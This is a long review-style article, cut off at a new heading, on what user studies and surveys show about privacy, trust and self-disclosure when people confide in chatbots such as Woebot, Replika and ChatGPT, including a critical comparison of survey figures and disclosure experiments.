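# Privacy and trust when people confide in chatbots: what user studies have found

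## What kinds of chatbots do people confide in, and how have researchers studied it?

Self-disclosure means telling another party personal information, and many people now do it with chatbots, writing about grief, loneliness, illness and failing relationships. A therapist who hears such things has a professional duty of confidentiality, but a chatbot conversation involves no such professional, and the company that runs the chatbot usually keeps a copy. Researchers in psychology, communication, computer security and law have therefore asked users how private they think these conversations are, how they feel when a chatbot refuses or redirects a sensitive subject, and how much they trust it.

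The chatbots people confide in fall into three groups by intended purpose. Mental-health chatbots usually offer exercises and mood tracking; the best-known is Woebot, launched in 2017. Companion chatbots, such as Replika, play a friend or partner and have a name, a personality and an appearance. General assistants, such as ChatGPT, handle tasks of any kind, and people also confide in them.

Users do not keep to these categories. Character.AI, a companion platform, has offered a character called "Licensed CBT Therapist" that has reportedly hosted nearly 20 million chats (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026, *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*). CBT, or cognitive behavioral therapy, teaches people to notice and correct distorted thoughts. Researchers also define the categories differently. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy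 Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 American adults about "general-purpose" chatbots and counted Replika among them, so two of their interviewees were talking about a companion chatbot.

### From scripts to open conversation

People confided in chatbots long before the programs could interpret much of what users typed. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by picking a keyword out of the user's sentence and turning it into a question. People still told it personal things.

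Woebot used a more elaborate version of the same principle. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) describes it as a decision tree. Each conversation opened with a question about what the user was doing and how they felt. The user answered with a word or an emoji, and the program followed a branch to a short video, a word game or a sympathetic reply. Users could type freely, but at most points they chose from suggested replies, and the program analyzed typed text only at certain points to choose the next branch. On the first day, Woebot told users that it was more like a "choose your own adventure self-help book" than a person and that it could not fully understand what they needed.

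Scripted chatbots limit how much people can confide in them. A user might type three paragraphs about a divorce, and the program would use them to select an answer written months earlier. Golden and Aboujaoude note that emotionally rich statements and long exchanges often overwhelmed these systems and frustrated users.

Large language models removed that limit. These are programs trained on huge amounts of text that generate replies word by word in response to what the user writes. The user can start anywhere, go into detail, contradict themselves and return to the subject an hour later, and the reply will usually take those details into account. The drawback is that nobody has written or approved the reply beforehand. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and scripted products quickly became less competitive. Wysa, another mental-health chatbot, now combines generated text with fixed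 rules. Woebot's maker retired its app on June 30, 2025, which Golden and Aboujaoude attribute to both regulatory uncertainty and a preference for generative systems.

### Where a message goes

When a user tells a general assistant that their drinking has begun to frighten them, the app sends the message over the internet to the company's servers. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading it in transit, but the company's machines have to decrypt it to process it. A server sends the model the new message along with the earlier conversation and, on products with a memory feature, may add details saved from past chats. The server then sends the model's reply to the user's phone, and the company stores both sides of the exchange, normally under the user's account. Automated systems may scan the message for signs of danger or broken rules, and if they flag it, a staff member may read it. In *When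 Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) follow such conversations to the police and the courts in cases where a company decides to report a threat.

The main difference between confiding in a chatbot and confiding by email is who receives the message. An email provider keeps the text but delivers it to another person. A chatbot is a program running on the company's computers, so the confidant and the data holder are the same system. If the chatbot promises to keep a secret, that doesn't affect what the servers store, because the model generating the promise doesn't control them.

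Woebot's closure showed the company's control over users' conversations. The company gave users until June 30 to download their conversation history and pledged to anonymize all account data after July 31, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). Users can avoid sending their conversations to a company by running a model on their own computer, and people on companion-app forums ask each other how to do this.

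### Three ways of thinking about privacy

Because one system fills both roles, the question of whether a conversation is private has at least two answers. Masur (2020), in *How Online Privacy Literacy Supports Self-Data Protection and Self-Determination*, distinguishes between horizontal privacy, which concerns other users, and vertical privacy, which concerns companies and institutions. Someone who hides a Facebook post from their boss gains horizontal privacy, but Facebook can still read the post. Masur argues that such settings protect only horizontal privacy, and that the feeling of safety they create may lead people to disclose more, which gives the company more data.

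For chatbots, horizontal privacy concerns friends, relatives and colleagues who might see the chat, and also the chatbot itself to the extent that the user treats it as a person. Vertical privacy concerns the company, its partners, courts and governments. A teenager who deletes a conversation so that a parent won't find it on the phone has protected their horizontal privacy, but the company may still have a copy. Chiu and Foote (2026), who interviewed 15 users of companion apps, argue that users deal with both kinds of privacy in the same conversation, so they apply the habits of friendship to a conversation that a company's data practices govern.

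Those habits are the subject of Communication Privacy Management, a theory that the communication scholar Sandra Petronio developed from studies of families, patients and friends. Petronio and Child (2020), in *Conceptualization and Operationalization*, set out its main ideas. People believe that they own their private information (ownership). When they tell someone, that person becomes a co-owner, but the original owner still expects to decide who else may know, how much, and how far the co-owner may use their own judgment (control). When the rules for sharing the information break down, the result is called turbulence. Suppose a woman tells her sister that she is pregnant and asks her not to tell anybody, but the sister mentions it to their mother. The woman is angry, and next time she tells her sister later, or tells her less.

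It is hard to say who co-owns what a user tells a chatbot. The program won't repeat it to the user's family. The company holds the text, but the user never asked the company to keep it secret and only accepted its terms of service, in most cases without reading them. Chiu and Foote asked their interviewees whether the information belonged to them or to the company, and how much control they had over deleting it.

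The third approach, contextual integrity, starts from the information rather than the relationship. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed that privacy does not require secrecy but depends on whether information moves in a way that suits the setting it came from. Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, a passage in a textbook on social research, gives an example: most people would not mind if their doctor sent their records to another doctor, but would mind if the doctor sold the same records to a marketing company. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, lists five things needed to describe such a flow: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves (in confidence, say, or with consent). If any of these changes, the flow has to be judged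 again.

This makes contextual integrity useful for identifying changes that the user never sees. When a staff member reviews the message about drinking, the words are the same, but the recipient and purpose are new. A chatbot's memory can cause a similar problem without involving an outsider. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) uses the term "contextual migration" for cases where a system properly obtains information in one setting and then carries it into another, as when a health detail shared for advice turns up in a conversation about something else.

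The theory is hard to apply here because it judges information flows against settled norms, and, as Cheon and colleagues acknowledge, there are none yet for talking to a chatbot. They compare chats with counseling, private messages and public posts, and find that each resembles a chat only in some respects. They then adopt their own baseline, under which a company may use a conversation to generate replies but must justify any other use. They call this a normative choice, not an observation about users. Empirical studies are needed to find out what users themselves consider appropriate.

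### What "trust" refers to

People who say they trust a chatbot may mean different things. They may mean that it will not tell anyone they know or think less of them, which concerns horizontal privacy. They may mean that the company will not misuse what they wrote, which concerns vertical privacy. Or they may mean that the advice is good, which has nothing to do with privacy.

A person can have one kind of trust in a chatbot without another. A young woman in Kwesi and colleagues' study felt safer describing traumatic experiences to ChatGPT than to a person, because it would not judge her. She also thought its maker was not entirely honest about what information it used. If a survey had asked her only to rate her trust in ChatGPT from one to five, her answer would have had no clear meaning.

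The distinction also matters for over-trust, which means relying on a system more than its reliability or confidentiality warrants. A user may correctly believe that a chatbot will never tell their family but trust the company too much, or be wary of the company but far too ready to follow the chatbot's advice. Design can blur these three kinds of trust. Chiu and Foote cite earlier research in which avatars and a friendly manner raised users' trust and their sense of privacy, although neither feature affects what a server stores.

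### What each research method can show

Most evidence about users' reasoning comes from interviews, where researchers can ask why, follow up on odd remarks and discover beliefs that questionnaire writers had not thought of. Kwesi and colleagues left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material to avoid attracting people who already worried about it, and raised the subject only partway through the conversation. Participants still had to rely on memory and may have shaded their answers toward what sounded sensible, and the researchers had no chat logs to check the answers against.

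Interview studies are small by design, and researchers usually justify the size by saturation, the point at which further interviews bring up no new themes. Kwesi and colleagues reached it after 17 interviews, and four more added no themes. Chiu and Foote reached it after about ten and held five more. Saturation is evidence that researchers have heard the main views among the kind of people they recruited, but they may still have missed rarer ones. A view held by one user in twenty would be missing from about a third of random samples of 21 people.

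Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 people who used a chatbot for mental health support at least once a month. Seven assumed that health-privacy rules such as HIPAA, the US law that binds doctors and insurers, covered their chats. The interviews show that this misconception exists and how people arrive at it, but not that a third of users share it. The sample included only regular users who had signed up to Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Because the interviews were loosely structured, others may have held the belief without saying so. Even if the 21 had been a random draw from all users, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 15 and 57 percent.

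To estimate how many people confide in chatbots, researchers need representative surveys, in which they select people so that the sample mirrors a population and can calculate a margin of error. Opt-in panels are cheaper, but anyone may join. Researchers can adjust the results for age or sex, but not fully for whatever made people volunteer. Golden and Aboujaoude compare two surveys. In a nationally representative survey from late 2025, 19.2 percent of American adolescents and young adults had used a chatbot for mental health advice. In an opt-in survey of 499 American adults who said they had a mental health condition, 48.7 percent had used tools like ChatGPT for help with it. These figures don't contradict each other, because the surveys differed in sampling, population, and wording.

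Online recruitment can also attract fake sign-ups. When Fitzpatrick and colleagues recruited students for their Woebot trial, 115 sign-ups confirmed their interest by email, and the researchers judged that 45 came from automated programs. Representative surveys avoid most of these problems, but like other questionnaires, they limit people to the answers on offer, and some people will not admit to a stranger that they confide in a machine.

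In diary studies, participants write down their experiences soon after they happen, over days or weeks. This reduces memory errors and shows how feelings change from one conversation to the next. Keeping a diary is tiresome, so samples are small and people drop out, and having to record every conversation may change the conversations people have.

Some researchers study forum posts, which people write without a researcher questioning them. For *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*, Azam, Karim and Das (2026) collected 2,909 posts from 79 Reddit communities over one year. Reddit users write under pseudonyms, which makes it easier to discuss a subject as stigmatized as romance with a chatbot. But the researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "privacy" and "delete account", and people who are content seldom post about it, so the collection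 cannot show how common privacy worries are among users in general. Azam and colleagues also warn that the posts show what users believe about the platforms, not what the platforms do.

Chat logs record what people typed, so they don't rely on memory. They can also cover far more people than other methods can. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15 percent of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Outsiders cannot easily check such a figure, because the company holds the logs and decides what counts as a sign. Logs also don't show what users were thinking. Someone who leaves out a husband's name might be cautious about the company or might simply not have needed to mention it. Users also may not have expected researchers to read their messages.

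Only experiments give firm answers about cause. Fitzpatrick and colleagues randomly assigned 70 students to two weeks with Woebot or to an electronic book about depression, and depression scores fell only in the Woebot group. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed at the start, but it does not prevent bias that arises later. In this study, 31 percent of the book group did not return for the second questionnaire, compared with 9 percent of the Woebot group, and everyone knew which treatment they had received. Researchers can use the same design to vary a single feature, such as a privacy notice or a friendlier tone, and measure how much people then disclose. Participants in such a study know that researchers are watching, and they have usually used the chatbot for only minutes or weeks, while some users of companion apps have been talking to theirs for years.

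## How many people confide in chatbots, and do they think it is private?

The most useful American figures come from an Elon University survey described in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026). The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 adults who use the internet between May 18 and 22, 2026. It then kept 4,031 of them, chosen so that the group resembled a Census Bureau sample in gender, age, race and education.

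To get the full questionnaire, respondents had to use AI chatbots more than about once a year and to have used one in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes: amusing themselves, sharing thoughts and experiences, getting advice on personal matters such as relationships, finding company when lonely, discussing their feelings, role-playing, or romantic chat. After weighting, 27 percent of internet-using adults qualified. A thousand of them answered 80 questions, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. That margin covers only chance error, and YouGov's panel members are volunteers, so the limits of opt-in panels apply here too.

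The center calls these people "AI companion users", which is a little misleading because the survey mostly describes what people do with general assistants. In the six months before the survey, 83 percent of them had used ChatGPT and 64 percent Gemini, while 8 percent had used Character.AI. Asked about their relationship with AI, 45 percent said it was just a tool, like a search engine or calculator, and 17 percent said it had become something like a friend or confidant.

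### How many tell it secrets

Rainie and Husser asked the thousand users, "Do you ever tell AI things that you would NOT tell other people?" Thirty-nine percent said yes. Multiplying 27 percent by 39 percent gives 10.5 percent, or about one internet-using adult in ten. Allowing for sampling error in both figures, the range is roughly 9 to 12 percent.

The estimate could still be too low, because the pollsters asked only people who passed the screening. Someone who uses ChatGPT for work, but also asks it about a lump they have hidden from their husband, might not have picked any of the seven purposes.

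Younger people and heavier users were more likely to have told AI something they would not tell others. The share was 45 percent among people aged 18 to 44 and 28 percent among those 45 and older. It was 53 percent among daily users and 34 percent among people who used a chatbot a few times a week or month. It was also higher among people with few close relationships, at 47 percent for those with two or fewer compared with 32 percent for those with six or more.

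The 39 percent who said yes may have meant very different things. Two of the written answers in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a shorter report on the same survey, come from people who would both count toward that figure. One, who has bipolar disorder, tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts but hides them from family to spare them worry, and from a therapist for fear of being forced into hospital. The other spends hours on random topics that they wouldn't bring up with other people.

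### How private they think it is

The same people also rated how far they trusted that their conversations with AI were "private and confidential". The published summary combines the top two answers into one figure, 31 percent. Answers across the full scale are more mixed, and they differ a good deal by age.

| Trust that chats are private | All | Ages 18–44 | Ages 45+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely | 13% | 16% | 6% |
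| Quite a lot | 18% | 21% | 14% |
| Somewhat | 26% | 27% | 24% |
| A little | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Not at all | 22% | 18% | 30% |
| Don't know | 4% | 2% | 9% |

Fewer people had high trust in a chatbot's confidentiality than in its information and advice, which 46 percent trusted highly. Trust in confidentiality also rose steeply with use. Forty-seven percent of daily users trusted it completely or quite a lot, compared with 24 percent of people who used chatbots a few times a week or month and 8 percent of those who used them a few times a year, though that last group had only about 80 people. People may become more trusting as they get used to a chatbot, or people who are already trusting may be more likely to use one every day. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

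Openness was much more common than trust in confidentiality. Of those surveyed, 73 percent agreed that they were open and honest when chatting with AI, 37 percent strongly and 36 percent somewhat. Openness also varied less with age than trust did. In the younger group 75 percent agreed, compared with 70 percent in the older group, which had far less faith in confidentiality.

The published tables don't show how many people were open with a chatbot but lacked high trust that their chats were private, but it must be at least 42 percent of these users. Of every 100, 73 are open and 69 lack high trust. Even if all 27 who did not say they were open are among those 69, the other 42 must be open. If the two answers were unrelated, the figure would be about 50 percent. The real number is probably a bit below that, since daily users were both more open and more trusting.

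The 69 percent includes people who trusted the confidentiality "somewhat" and people who didn't know, so not all of them were distrustful. Counting only those who answered "a little" or "not at all" leaves 39 percent, and the same calculation then gives a minimum overlap of 12 percent. Being "open and honest" is also a weak measure of confiding, because people can be honest with a chatbot about impersonal things such as recipes. The share of users who tell AI things they would not tell others and are also in the 69 percent is at least 8 percent and could be as high as 39 percent.

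The question also doesn't separate horizontal from vertical privacy, so someone who answers "quite a lot" may be thinking of privacy from a spouse or from the company.

### Why other surveys give other numbers

Pew Research Center's figure looks much lower. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults from February 17 to 23. Forty-nine percent said they had ever used a chatbot. Ten percent of all adults, or a fifth of the users, had used one "for emotional support or advice", and 4 percent had used one for companionship. Pew recruits its panel through random sampling and interviews some members by phone, so it also reaches people who are not online. But many people decline at some stage, and Pew puts the cumulative response rate at 3 percent.

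Most of the difference between Elon's 27 percent and Pew's 10 percent comes from their definitions. Elon counted people who used AI to amuse themselves, and two-thirds of its group had done so. Pew asked about fun separately and found that 25 percent of adults used chatbots for it. Under Elon's definition, Pew's total would have been at least 25 percent.

The surveys also agree fairly well on the narrower uses. Thirty-two percent of Elon's group had discussed their feelings with AI in the past six months, or about 9 percent of internet-using adults. Thirty-eight percent had sought advice on personal matters, or about 10 percent of internet-using adults. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added. Yet later in the same questionnaire, 50 percent agreed at least somewhat that they used AI "to talk through personal problems or feelings", which would be 13 or 14 percent of internet-using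 adults. Evidently, some people agree with a statement about themselves that they would not tick on a list of recent activities.

KFF, a nonprofit that studies health policy, polled 1,343 adults in English and Spanish between February 24 and March 2. *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, a page by the polling firm SSRS, reports that 16 percent had used AI in the past year for mental health information or advice. That figure may include people who confided nothing, such as someone who only looked up the side effects of an antidepressant. A separate YouGov poll found that only 4 percent of adults had used an "AI mental health tool". A person who tells ChatGPT about panic attacks might well say no to that, because ChatGPT is not sold as a mental health product. Some of the difference may also be due to timing, as chatbot use has grown quickly.

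Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in late June 2026 for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. Eighteen percent said they used chatbots to get health information that they were uncomfortable talking about, nearly twice the share who used one for emotional support in February. Many people who don't see chatbots as a source of comfort may still ask one about an embarrassing symptom.

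| Survey | Use it asked about | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rainie and Husser | Any of seven social or emotional uses, including amusement, in the past six months | 27% of internet-using adults |
| Rainie and Husser | Discussing feelings, in the past six months | About 9% of internet-using adults |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Emotional support or advice, ever | 10% of adults |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Companionship, ever | 4% of adults |
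| SSRS | Mental health information or advice, in the past year | 16% of adults |
| YouGov | An "AI mental health tool", ever | 4% of adults |
| Pew Research Center | Health information they are uncomfortable talking about, ever | 18% of adults |

Polls differ even on how many people use chatbots. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that in another Elon poll, conducted from May 14 to 18, 65 percent of adults said they had used a large language model in the past week. That figure should be lower than Pew's 49 percent, which counts everyone who had ever used a chatbot. Growth in the three months between the polls might explain some of the gap. The wording might too, because people could count AI features in other software as a language model but not as a chatbot. Differences in who joins each panel probably also matter. If AI users were overrepresented in Elon's May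 surveys, the estimate that one adult in ten tells AI secrets is somewhat high.

The companies' own chat logs give other figures. According to Newsday, OpenAI puts 9 percent of all ChatGPT messages in a category it calls "self-expression", which covers casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection. That share has more than doubled since August 2024. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, examined a million conversations and found that about 6 percent of users came for "personal guidance", mostly about health or careers. Neither number is comparable with the surveys. OpenAI counts messages, so one person who writes to ChatGPT every night can count for more than dozens who asked for advice once. Anthropic sampled conversations, whereas the pollsters asked about six months or a lifetime, so its sample would often miss a person who confided in a chatbot only once.

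### A survey from a company with a product to sell

DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, which the search company conducted in June 2026, gives a higher estimate of secret-telling. It found that 32 percent of AI users had told a chatbot something they had withheld from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. The share was 56 percent among users who called themselves AI enthusiasts, and 43 percent among parents with children at home, compared with 25 percent among users without children at home.

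DuckDuckGo has an interest in the result because it promotes its own chatbot service, Duck.ai, as private and recommends it in the same post. The sample of 1,944 adults came from an online panel. The company set quotas for age, gender and region but did not weight the answers, so its stated 2.2-point margin of error makes the figures look more precise than they are.

The wording of DuckDuckGo's question probably also raises its figure of 32 percent. On Elon's figures, only 16 to 21 percent of chatbot users tell AI things they would not tell others, depending on whether 65 or 49 percent of adults use chatbots. DuckDuckGo's question counts anything kept from any one of the people listed, and most adults have told their partner something they have not told a colleague. Elon's phrase, "other people", suggests keeping it from everyone. DuckDuckGo blurs this difference when it describes the 43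 percent of parents as having told AI something they had "never shared with another person".

Only 14 percent of respondents to DuckDuckGo's survey mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data, and 39 percent had no trust in them at all. The sample includes people who don't use AI, which explains part of the gap with the 31 percent from Elon's question about confidentiality. Another likely reason is that DuckDuckGo's question names the companies, so it covers only vertical privacy.

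DuckDuckGo also found that 53 percent of respondents did not know or were not sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and that 25 percent knew that courts or police can subpoena chats. Fifty-eight percent were uncomfortable with companies using their conversations for training.

### Worry among users and non-users

Representative polls from 2026 also find widespread worry about privacy, including among people who still share information. In KFF's poll, 77 percent of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools. Thirteen percent had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes, and 65 percent of these people were concerned. So about one in twelve American adults has uploaded such information and worries about its privacy. Unlike the 42 percent from Elon's survey, this overlap is a direct count,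 because KFF compared the answers of the same people.

Users seem calmer in Pew's June survey than in KFF's. Of the 34 percent of adults who used chatbots for health, 29 percent said they would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with one, 42 percent somewhat comfortable, and 26 percent not too comfortable or not comfortable at all. These results do not necessarily contradict KFF's, because a person can be "somewhat comfortable" uploading a blood test and also "concerned" about where it goes, and each question measures only one of those attitudes.

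The people most worried about privacy may not use chatbots at all. Gottfried and colleagues asked the 51 percent of adults who never use one why they don't, and 54 percent said concern about how their personal information would be used was a major reason. Only lack of interest was cited more often, at 60 percent. Privacy is therefore a major reason that about 28 percent of all adults don't use chatbots, roughly the same share as Elon's group of social and emotional users. Elon did not ask any of these non-users its question about confidentiality, so its 31 percent measures trust only among people who had already chosen to talk to a chatbot.

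## Why do people tell a chatbot what they would not tell a person?

Elon's pollsters invited everyone who told AI things they would not tell other people to describe those things in their own words. Rainie and Husser published about 240 of the answers. In most of them, people named a subject, such as hair loss, money, a miscarriage, a cheating partner or a sexually transmitted disease, without explaining why they told AI about it. People who gave a reason usually mentioned judgment. About fifteen wrote that other people would judge them or that AI did not. One found it easier to share deep feelings with a chatbot because "AI is not people".

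A few respondents wanted to spare others. One cries to AI instead of bothering a husband, friends and family. Another fakes a smile so that friends and family won't worry, and tells AI how bad the depression is. Someone else said that people rarely take enough time to understand a complicated thought, and one respondent asked AI for advice about relatives because they did not like to gossip. It is unclear how common each reason is, since the center published only a selection of answers and asked about experiences, not motives.

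About ten people used the survey's answer space to refuse to answer. One asked, "Why would I tell you?" Another had told a chatbot embarrassing childhood stories but would not repeat them there because "people are going to read this". This person had already typed the stories into a company's system, so they objected to a human reading them.

People also like that chatbots are always available. For *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people and surveyed 202 who had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Half of those surveyed used ChatGPT and half used Replika. Users of both liked the humanlike warmth and personal replies, but they also liked the constant availability and what the researchers call "inexhaustible tolerance", which no friend can offer. The researchers recruited partly from online fan groups for each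 chatbot, so the study probably missed people who had tried one and found it useless.

Several of these reasons amount to gains in horizontal privacy. People who avoid judgment or gossip, or who hide depression from their family, even out of kindness, control what friends and relatives know. Availability has little to do with privacy, but it can lead people to tell a chatbot a secret first, because it will answer at three in the morning.

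Confiding in a chatbot instead of a person does not improve vertical privacy, meaning privacy from institutions such as courts. Three of the Elon respondents said they discuss legal matters with AI. One explained that these matters were not relevant to the people around them. That is a good reason not to tell a neighbor, but it gives no protection if a court demands the chat.

People sometimes tell chatbots other people's secrets too. One respondent tells AI "Things my friends say I need to keep secret." In Petronio's terms, the respondent is a co-owner who is breaking the owners' rule, though they might say that telling a chatbot doesn't count as telling anyone.

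### Safer than a friend

Chiu and Foote examined this feeling of safety most closely. They interviewed their 15 companion-app users over Zoom between February 17 and March 1, 2025, for 30 minutes to an hour each. The eight men and seven women were aged 18 to 44, and ten mainly used Replika. The researchers recruited them through a paid research site and a Reddit forum for Replika users, and deliberately included a few people who said they had never shared anything private with a companion.

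Many interviewees felt safer confiding in the companion than in someone they knew, because it had no connection to their social circle. None worried that it would spread what they said or damage their reputation, and one said that with Replika there was "no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". They talked to their companions about mental and physical health, money and family troubles, and several were more willing to seek support from the chatbot than from people around them.

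One interviewee gave a reason to trust a friend more than a chatbot. People who tell a friend's secrets lose the friend, so a person has more to lose by breaking a confidence. A chatbot has no such reason to keep quiet, and the only thing that stops it from telling the user's friends is that it doesn't know them.

Some users kept to the rules they would follow with a person. One treated the conversation like talking behind someone's back, and said nothing they would be afraid of that person hearing. Another shared secrets about relationships and sex but held back the "deep, deep secrets". Many also withheld details that could identify them, such as names or photos.

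The companion's warmth weakened these limits. One interviewee said that it was easy to "overshare, especially by mistake". Four shared more than they had intended because they felt seen or heard, and the companion's memory of earlier chats strengthened that feeling. Several said they were more careful with ChatGPT or Gemini. One called ChatGPT a "very intelligent box" that they put information into, but said the companion seemed almost to have an identity.

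The interviews can't establish that a friendlier design makes people say more. People open Replika to talk and ChatGPT to get something done, so they would probably tell Replika more even if both had the same manner. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation* reviews experiments on one common technique, in which the chatbot tells the user things about "itself", and the results are mixed. One such chatbot led users to share deeper thoughts and emotions over time, while another failed to create any intimacy even when it made deep disclosures in return.

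### Four weeks with Woebot and Wysa

A diary study shows how trust forms in people who had not sought out a chatbot for company. For *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (2025), Xu, Lee and colleagues asked 26 university students to use Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each, in random order. The study ran between September 2022 and May 2023, when both apps still relied mainly on scripted paths. The students took screenshots of moments that affected them and discussed them with a researcher every week, which produced more than 110 hours of recordings.

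Eighteen students felt at least a light bond with one of the chatbots. Xu and colleagues sorted the reasons into six themes, one of which was the value of a private, nonjudgmental conversation. Students said they opened up more when they did not fear judgment and shared more personal details when they believed their data was secure. One trusted Woebot because "It will not speak out about what I said". Replika users described the same reassurance that other people would not find out what they had said.

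Privacy seems to have mattered less than the quality of the conversation, however. Eighteen students mentioned privacy or judgment, while between 22 and 26 commented on each of the other themes, such as whether they could type freely or whether the advice was useful. One student thought Woebot seemed very private and did not worry about leaks, but formed no bond with either chatbot.

Students who had been confiding in a chatbot could lose trust in it when something reminded them of the company behind it. One said that being reminded Wysa was "just an app" whose developer needed good app store ratings interrupted the flow of the conversation. Another felt less connected when the chatbot seemed too focused on promoting services.

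The students received NZ$50 for completing the study and knew they would discuss their chats with a researcher. They probably confided less than someone who downloads an app alone and in distress. Their comments are better evidence of what makes a chatbot seem trustworthy than of what people will tell it.

### Testing the reasons in experiments

Researchers knew long before chatbots that people admit more when nobody seems to be watching. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) reviews this work. People report more drinking, drug use and sexual partners on a questionnaire they fill in alone than in an interview. They are also more honest face to face if they can write down an answer and seal it in an envelope, even though they know somebody will read it later. A 1996 review of experiments found that people disclosed more on computer questionnaires than through traditional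 methods, especially about illegal or stigmatized behavior, and suggested that computers create an "illusion of privacy".

Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested whether this would still happen if the computer had a face and a sympathetic manner. They recruited 239 people through Craigslist, and each had a spoken interview about mood and health with SimSensei, an animated woman on a screen. She asked how well they slept, nodded, and said she was sorry to hear bad news. The researchers told some participants that a computer program was running the interview, and told the others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and was choosing what the character said.

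A person operated the character in some sessions and software did in others, regardless of what the researchers had told the participant, so some participants were misinformed. This design makes it possible to separate the effect of believing that nobody is listening from the effect of talking to a machine.

Participants who believed a computer was operating the interviewer were less afraid of how the interviewer saw them than those who believed a person was (average scores of 16.5 and 18.6). They also tried less hard to make a good impression (56.3 and 59.8). The effect on trying to make a good impression was 0.37 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores. A d of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The paper gives 0.75 for fear, but its reported means and test statistic imply about 0.39.

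Neither score depended on who was actually operating the character. People who wrongly believed they were alone with a program felt as safe as people who really were. So users can feel this safe with ChatGPT or Replika whatever the company does with their messages, and a staff member's review of a flagged conversation won't change that unless the user hears about it.

The experiment has several weaknesses. The researchers excluded 85 of the 239 participants: 21 because the hidden operator had learned which story the participant had heard, nine because the software failed, and most of the rest because they gave the wrong answer when asked who controlled the character. Excluding people for what they came to believe can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. The two effects were only just statistically significant, and the researchers measured how people said they felt, not how much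 they revealed. The human alternative was also a stranger listening from another room, and most people would find a stranger less appealing than a close friend.

The effect may be stronger in people who fear judgment most. Kang (2010), in *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure*, concluded that virtual humans can draw more personal information from socially anxious people than human interviewers can. A chatbot's form may matter too. Gratch and colleagues cite a study in which people described themselves more flatteringly over time to an animated character, but more candidly over time to a text-based system. The text-based system is closer to how most people use a chatbot.

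*Replika in the Metaverse* describes an experiment by Ho and colleagues in which 98 people disclosed something to a partner over an online chat platform. Those who believed their partner was a chatbot benefited as much emotionally, relationally and psychologically as those who believed it was a person. The psychological benefits came from talking about feelings, not facts. If the researchers split the group evenly, they could reliably have detected only a difference of more than about half a standard deviation, so they could have missed a modest advantage for human listeners. In a Stanford dissertation, Ho (2018) reported that the way people disclosed, and their later well-being, did differ depending on whether the partner was a human or a computer.

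Language models complicate the explanation because their replies can now be better than a stranger's. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, an experiment from January 2026, found that people felt closer to an AI partner than to a human one after a deep conversation, but only if they had been told the AI was human. The model's replies appeared to reveal more about the "speaker" than the human replies did, and people felt closer to partners who revealed more, although this explained only about 6 percent of the variation in closeness. These results are compatible with those of Gratch and colleagues, because a person may feel both less close to something they know is a machine and less afraid of it.

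The clearest contrary result comes from Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* They asked 373 people recruited through Prolific to imagine a mental health consultation that opened with the patient feeling disconnected from friends and family. Everyone read the same transcript, which ended with a question about whether the patient ever saw or heard things that others didn't. One group imagined a doctor in the room, another saw a text chat with a doctor, and a third saw a text chat with a chatbot called MindGuideBot. Participants then rated how likely they would be to disclose private information, and how free they felt from constraint and judgment.

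| Who asked the question | Willingness to disclose | Feeling of freedom | Agreed it was a machine (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, face to face | 4.78 | 4.76 | 3.10 |
| Doctor, by text | 4.23 | 4.52 | 5.12 |
| Chatbot | 3.85 | 4.44 | 5.92 |

People were least willing to confide in the chatbot. The gap between the chatbot and the doctor in the room (Cohen's d = 0.59) was larger than either effect in the SimSensei experiment. The gap between the chatbot and the doctor by text was only 0.22 and could have been due to chance. The three groups did not differ significantly in how free they felt, so there was no sign that talking to a machine made people more open. Alsaad and colleagues suggest that people hesitate because AI systems seem to lack accountability and moral responsibility.

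The last column of the table shows that most people who were supposed to be texting with a doctor tended to agree that they had chatted with a machine, so the experiment did not cleanly separate the two text chats. The participants also did not disclose anything real. A patient who hears voices may prefer a doctor because a doctor can examine and treat them, without trusting a chatbot's discretion any less.

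On this evidence, believing that nobody is listening makes people somewhat less afraid of judgment, and users are right to give that as a reason. It doesn't follow that people generally prefer to confide in machines, because Elon's respondents had chosen which secrets to take to AI, while Alsaad and colleagues assigned their participants both the secret and the listener.

### People who hold back

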